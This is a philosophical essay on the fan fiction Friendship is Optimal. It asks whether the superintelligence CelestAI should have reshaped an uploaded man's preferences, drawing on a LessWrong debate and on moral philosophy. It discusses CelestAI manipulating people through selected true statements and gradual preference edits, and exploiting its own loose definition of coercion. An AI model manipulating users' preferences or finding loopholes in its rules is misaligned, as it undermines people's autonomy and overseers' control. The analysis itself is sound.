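In *MLP*, an essay on the cartoon and its fans, Gwern Branwen recalls that the novella split readers evenly between those who saw a utopia and those who saw a particularly horrifying dystopia. Branwen gives no figures, so "evenly" is an impression. One reader, whose reaction Branwen calls typical, expected life in the story's world to be hellish but still better than life in the real one. This reaction suggests that the two camps disagree less than they seem to, since a world can be much better than ours and still be a terrible waste of what a superintelligence could have done.

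The case for Equestria as a utopia rests on comparing it with the Earth as it is. Hardly anyone in Equestria is ill or lonely, nobody has to die, and residents keep much of what they cared about. If those were the only two options, a reasonable person could choose Equestria.

Readers who find the story horrifying are often thinking of what happens outside the shards. TV Tropes raises the question of what it was like for those who stayed behind to watch civilization collapse, and what the inhabitants of other planets endured when CelestAI arrived for their resources. Other readers object to uploading itself, because if a copy of your mind isn't you, CelestAI killed nearly everyone who walked into one of its centers. Lars would then have died drunk on his first visit as a customer, and Hoppy Times would be a different, cheerful person with Lars's memories.

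In 2016, the Eldraeverse commenter treated the story as a lucky near miss. Hanna got almost everything right, but a tiny error produced both the happy ponies and the dead galaxies. Most attempts to build such a machine would have gone far worse, as Robert's nearly did.

None of these settles whether Lars has a good life. A reader can be appalled by what happens to the aliens and still think he is having a wonderful time, or can like Equestria and find his life there depressing. But one of the Eldraeverse commenter's complaints does apply to him. CelestAI creates new minds to serve the values of existing ones without checking whether those values are sane or ethical. It filled Lars's shard with mares because that suited him, and had no reason to ask whether he ought to want something else.

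## Should CelestAI have helped Lars to want more?

Two LessWrong users argued about this in the site's open thread for 3–10 February 2014. One, savageorange, thought that a life of satisfied instincts is barely human and faulted CelestAI for satisfying people without strengthening them (*All of savageorange's Comments + Replies*). Leonhart thought that a person could be happy with such a life, and happy to be happy with it, and that nobody has a duty to be endlessly upgradeable.

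They had started by discussing whether an AI should make people's friends and lovers to order. According to savageorange, such an AI should aim for healthy relationships instead of satisfied people, and CelestAI was an example of how not to do it. Leonhart asked what a healthy relationship contains beyond satisfied preferences, including people's preferences about their own preferences. In reply, savageorange said that it contains nothing more, but that some preferences make people stagnate and a good AI would leave those unsatisfied. Leonhart replied that stagnation matters only if you prefer not to stagnate.

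### What Lars wants to want

A second-order preference is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, someone who plays video games all day may wish they enjoyed exercise instead. Someone else may have no such wish but want to live a long time, and a friend can point out that exercise would help. Leonhart was happy with help in both cases, but insisted that the helper find a suitable want the person already has, and not just add one.

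According to Leonhart, Lars didn't long to be a great artist or an enlightened monk, and as far as Leonhart remembered, Lars didn't wish he did either. He only had some leftover preferences that nobody could satisfy any more, and he sensibly had them removed.

Harry Frankfurt's paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) shows a gap in this argument. Frankfurt describes one drug addict who hates his craving, another who is glad of it, and a third, a "wanton", who doesn't care which of his desires wins. Neither the glad addict nor the wanton has any inner conflict, but only the glad addict endorses the way he lives. Leonhart's description of Lars fits either of them.

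Lars isn't a complete wanton, because he had a second-order preference when he asked CelestAI to make him enjoy being a pony. But that request was only about being a pony, so we can't tell from it whether he is glad that he mostly wants beer and mares or has never thought about it. If he hasn't, asking him to think about it would not override anything he values.

### Is Lars "bounded"?

When a friend seems stuck, we suggest a new band or a skiing trip and hope they like it. Leonhart thought we do this because we know so little about each other. CelestAI has read Lars's mind and already knows how he would respond to skiing. So if he hasn't changed, no fact it could tell him would lawfully lead him to a new preference.

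In reply, savageorange compared calling Lars "bounded" to saying that genes determine who people are. Both claims may be trivially true, but the bounds are so wide that they tell us very little. People often come to love things they expected to hate, and almost everyone has almost every human preference at some level, which the right conditions could bring out.

Leonhart's argument assumes that CelestAI would have told Lars any fact that could broaden his interests. But CelestAI is trying to satisfy Lars as much as possible, and he might be harder to satisfy if his interests were broader. So its silence is decent evidence that broader interests wouldn't make him more satisfied, but much weaker evidence that his interests couldn't be broadened.

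The claim about hidden preferences has a different problem, which is that if Lars has nearly every human preference somewhere inside him, he has bad ones too, including a preference for doing even less than he does now. So the reason for bringing out a preference can't be that it is hidden in him. A helper who encourages his interest in music and ignores his interest in arson is using some other standard, and Leonhart wanted that standard defended. Leonhart suspected it was just a matter of taste, and savageorange partly conceded this but still thought Lars could have a life that was better in many more ways.

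### Gandhi and the pill

Leonhart also objected that "preference" stops meaning much if it covers everything a brain could be made to want. In Leonhart's example, Gandhi's brain contains the wiring for a murderous frenzy, and a pill might set it off, but Gandhi prefers not to murder. Yudkowsky had made a similar example familiar on LessWrong, arguing that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he could foresee that he would then kill them.

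According to savageorange, anyone who has ever fantasised about killing someone could, without any pill, be gradually manipulated into enjoying real murder. This might work even on Gandhi if some part of him enjoyed violence.

Leonhart agreed that this is possible but said it isn't allowed. Leonhart would let you try to talk people into murder by telling them facts they don't know, pointing out that their preferences conflict, or giving them new moral arguments, but not by humming a tune that causes a "buffer overflow" in their brains. A buffer overflow happens when a computer program takes in more data than it has room for and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. Attackers use it to change a program through an input meant for something harmless. Leonhart thinks that someone who changes their mind because of an argument is still recognisably the same person, but that the tune breaks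 the connection between the old person and the new one.

Leonhart admitted that only a personal preference about methods cleanly separates the two, but added that this doesn't entitle anyone to overwrite that preference first. The argument is circular but not obviously wrong, because most people care how others try to change their minds, and a helper who starts by deleting that concern hardly respects it.

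But it protects Lars less than it protects Leonhart. Lars let CelestAI edit his feelings directly once he wanted the result, so he evidently doesn't insist on arguments. If CelestAI offered to make him enjoy physics and he said yes, Leonhart wouldn't object to the editing.

The month of misery that led to his first request is harder to excuse. Leonhart would excuse some rule-breaking on Earth, where getting everyone uploaded mattered more than anything else, but thought CelestAI had no excuse once it had complete control. Lars spent that month in Equestria, where CelestAI controlled everything around him.

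The month is an even bigger problem for the other side. Savageorange suggested that a friendly AI should get people to experience the sort of dissatisfaction that makes them reconsider what they want. CelestAI did almost exactly this when it let Lars be unhappy until he asked to change. Anyone who objects to the month has to explain why a similar one would be fine if Lars came out of it wanting to paint.

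### From BEER to READ

Leonhart's line between arguments and tunes may not hold against a superintelligence. As savageorange pointed out, changing someone's preferences is like a word ladder, the puzzle in which you turn one word into another by changing a letter at a time:

BEER → BEAR → BEAD → READ

A powerful enough AI could change a person one preference at a time, using only steps that seem legitimate, much as a word ladder turns one word into a quite different one through a series of real words. Brainwashing would be a crude last resort. If both methods produce the same person, savageorange saw no rational basis for favouring one of them.

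One reason to favour argument over a tune that overwrites preferences is that an argument can fail. An honest argument for taking up physics should persuade Lars only if he would get something out of it, whereas the tune would instil any preference equally well. Arguments therefore give people some protection against ending up with preferences that make no sense for them.

But this protection gets weaker when the speaker can search through millions of true statements for the few that will persuade the listener. Requiring each statement to be honest does little to limit what the speaker can persuade them of. In Hanna's office, CelestAI could tell Lars only what it believed, and he still came away convinced that it would never persuade normal people.

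Nor are people safe just because the steps are small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each conversation leaves 98 percent of a person's remaining original preferences alone. After 100 conversations, the share that has survived is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

or about 13 percent. Growing up changes people just as much, and most adults don't think anyone wronged the ten-year-old they used to be. The difference is that nobody planned the adult in detail and then chose every experience that would produce him.

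Small steps can also lead people toward simpler pleasures. *Technology will destroy human nature*, an essay about where voluntary self-modification might lead, imagines people altering their brains slightly, finding that permanent bliss no longer sounds so bad, and altering them slightly more. CelestAI could lead Lars to books by small steps, but that is no argument for doing it, because it could lead a scholar to the keg in the same way.

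The same comment gives a better reason to worry about Leonhart's rule. You can't define hacking a mind precisely enough to forbid a superintelligence from doing it, and the AI would find another way to the same result. CelestAI's definition of coercion is a good example, since it permitted nearly everything CelestAI did to Lars. But a rule can be worth having even if it is hard to write down. The difficulty of writing this one is a reason to restrict what the AI aims at as well as how it talks. An AI that answers Lars's questions about physics without trying to turn him into a physicist has much less reason to look for loopholes.

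### Nobody is perfectly consistent

The last disagreement was over whether Leonhart's contented Lars could exist. savageorange thought Lars could not be both human and fully consistent, and that any inconsistency would offer a way to change him. Leonhart thought consistency was more plausible in an uploaded mind, because it runs on tidied-up code rather than a temperamental biological brain.

People do have inconsistent preferences. Suppose Lars prefers parties to sleep, sleep to puzzles, and puzzles to parties. CelestAI could point this out, and he might agree that something has to change. But he could resolve the inconsistency by reversing any one of the three preferences, and consistency alone gives him no reason to choose one over another. If CelestAI always steered him towards puzzles, it would be adding a preference of its own.

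A person can also be inconsistent about some things and still be hard to sway on others. Someone with muddled views about money and politics can be quite settled about liking beer. Leonhart's argument requires only that Lars be stable about the things he cares about most, and plenty of people already are.

### Does a good life need growth?

In the 2008 essay *High Challenge*, Yudkowsky considers the prediction that machines will do all the work while people play computer games. Games take effort, so people will want programs that help them with the hard parts. But paying one programmer to make a game hard and another to make it easy is wasteful, so the game might as well be easy from the start. This reasoning ends with a player staring forever at a screen that reads "YOU WIN". Yudkowsky concludes that people value doing things over time, as well as how things turn out, and suggests getting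 rid of low-quality work to make room for better work.

This is convincing for activities whose fun lies in reaching a goal. Light Sparks would lose a lot if CelestAI handed him the solutions to his puzzles. It is less convincing for a keg party, which has no goal that CelestAI could spoil by making it easier. Effort isn't always a sign of growth, either. Online games such as *World of Warcraft* keep people busy for months with a trickle of points and slightly better swords, and many players later wonder what it was for.

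John Rawls made a more general case for growth in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to his Aristotelian Principle, people tend to enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more as those abilities become more developed or complex. For example, people who are good at both chess and draughts usually prefer to play chess. But Rawls also imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. We might first suspect that something was wrong with him, but Rawls accepted that if this really is his nature, a good life for him centres on counting grass. If Rawls is right, it should be easy to accept that a good life for Lars could centre on parties, since far more people can see their appeal.

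MrMind's *Natural wireheadings*, a LessWrong post addressed to whoever builds a friendly AI, asks for this kind of tolerance. It formally requests that some simple pleasures remain available at every point in MrMind's future, and says that any future without them would be a dystopia. The list includes sex, food and drink, dancing, laughing with others, resting when tired, scratching an itch and the relief of emptying one's bowels. Equestria might not provide the last of these, because CelestAI has removed the more tedious bodily functions.

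One commenter supported MrMind's right to all of this but predicted that he wouldn't want it for long. MrMind answered that he might, and asked the commenter not to build that doubt into an AI. His reply seems right for Lars too, because an AI that is sure people will outgrow beer may treat those who don't as faulty.

Other comments on *Natural wireheadings* suggest how much people differ. One person had played a favourite song about 4,000 times in a row and considered boredom a design flaw. Another loved obstacles, and admired vegan Orthodox Jews who found keeping kosher too easy and so decided to count some vegetables as milk and others as meat. The same amount of challenge probably wouldn't suit both of them.

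In ordinary life, another reason to develop your abilities is that other people need them. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom considers what happens to purpose when that reason disappears. Advanced technology would take away people's jobs and the point of much that they do in their free time. Going to the gym makes less sense, for example, if a pill makes you just as fit. He thinks much would survive, including pleasure, absorbing experiences, and activities people do for their own sake. People could also give themselves artificial purposes, as players do when they agree to the rules of a game.

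Equestria is a solved world of this kind, which narrows the gap between Lars and Light Sparks. CelestAI could solve any of the magical puzzles instantly, and nobody is waiting for the answers. If CelestAI taught Lars to love puzzles, he would gain a hobby but would be no more useful to anyone than he is now.

Bostrom thinks some purposes remain because people care who does a thing. If one of the mares wants a beer that Hoppy Times has brewed himself, CelestAI can't satisfy her by brewing it for him. He would then have a reason to learn something, and it would come from someone else in his shard rather than from a theory about what ponies ought to want.

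*Deep Utopia* also contains a comic story about a rich man who leaves his fortune for the benefit of his portable heater. The trustees eventually try to benefit it by giving it a mind. It is hard to say whether this did the heater any good, since it had no interests before. Lars is much easier to help because he already enjoys things, but the story is still a warning against assuming that a more sophisticated successor always benefits what it replaces.

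Lars could change without anyone deciding what he should become, as Peer does in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994). Peer, an uploaded man, has made more than 160,000 table legs on a lathe and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Leonhart's joke about the "ineffable bliss of carving chair legs" is probably a reference to him. Peer has also set up a program that gives him a new passion at random intervals. He wants his wants to change, so the program doesn't wrong him. CelestAI could describe this arrangement to Lars and ask if he would like it. If it asked once a century, the question would take only a few minutes of his time, and he could keep saying no.

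### Friends made to order

Although savageorange accepted that nobody else would suffer from Lars's habits, their final objection was that these habits isolate Lars himself. He is always at a party, but his companions are minds that CelestAI made to suit him, and he may rarely meet anyone else.

Yudkowsky had worried about something similar in *Interpersonal Entanglement* (2009), where he imagined men and women retreating to partners optimised for them until the sexes had nothing more to do with each other. According to a summary in *Seq Rerun Interpersonal Entanglement*, he worried because romance combines kindness to friends and family, negotiation with allies and the outwitting of enemies, so replacing it with something easier would make humans simpler.

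Yudkowsky mainly objected to "catgirls", LessWrong's name for artificial partners with no conscious mind. If the mares are conscious, as Butterscotch seems to be, Lars has someone to sympathise with. The worry about simplicity still applies, because a partner designed to want what he wants leaves him little to negotiate. Leonhart answered that relationships don't have to teach anybody anything to be valuable, and that comfortable companionship is worth having too. Most people would agree, but they would usually also want some friends who surprise them.

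The Straits Times opinion piece *A fake friend* (2025) calls AI companions counterfeits because friendship is voluntary and requires sincere care on both sides. Real friends have their own stresses and don't always respond perfectly, so they teach us to consider other people's needs. Lars's mares are better than chatbots if they really care about him. But if their needs never conflict with his, he has no occasion to learn to consider the needs of others.

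Lars may want more from his mares than he realises. In a paper on sexbots, the philosopher Steve Petersen cites a former escort, Veronica Monet, who says that men ask for the "girlfriend experience" because they want an intellectual and emotional connection. If that is true of men who pay for sex, a hedonist like Lars could easily want it too.

Other uploaded humans would be a good source of it. When a mare invites Hoppy Times to go climbing, the idea comes indirectly from CelestAI, which designed her to have it. An invitation from Light Sparks would come from someone who had a life before CelestAI. CelestAI could still choose which humans Hoppy Times met, but it would have to rely on people it hadn't designed. They could also become his friends.

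The mares also have interests, and they outnumber the stallions by nearly 100 to 1. Readers who ask whether Hoppy Times should want more seldom ask the same about the mares. Leonhart's test doesn't help with a newly made mare, since it requires a changed person to follow lawfully from the old one and she has no earlier self.

Petersen argues that it can be permissible to design people who by nature want to do work that others find unpleasant. The usual defence is that such people enjoy their lives and would otherwise not exist. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza are more worried. In "Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom" (2020), they imagine Sun Probe, a conscious AI built to want to fly into the Sun on a scientific mission and die there. It would go gladly, but they think its designers would have wronged it by making it value itself so little. They argue that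 designers of minds comparable to ours should give them a proper sense of their own worth and the freedom to explore other values.

Nothing so terrible happens to the mares, who spend their time at parties. But by this standard, CelestAI should have made them able to get tired of Hoppy Times and leave. That would also do more for Lars's friendships than teaching him to like puzzles, because he would know that the mares who stayed had some choice.
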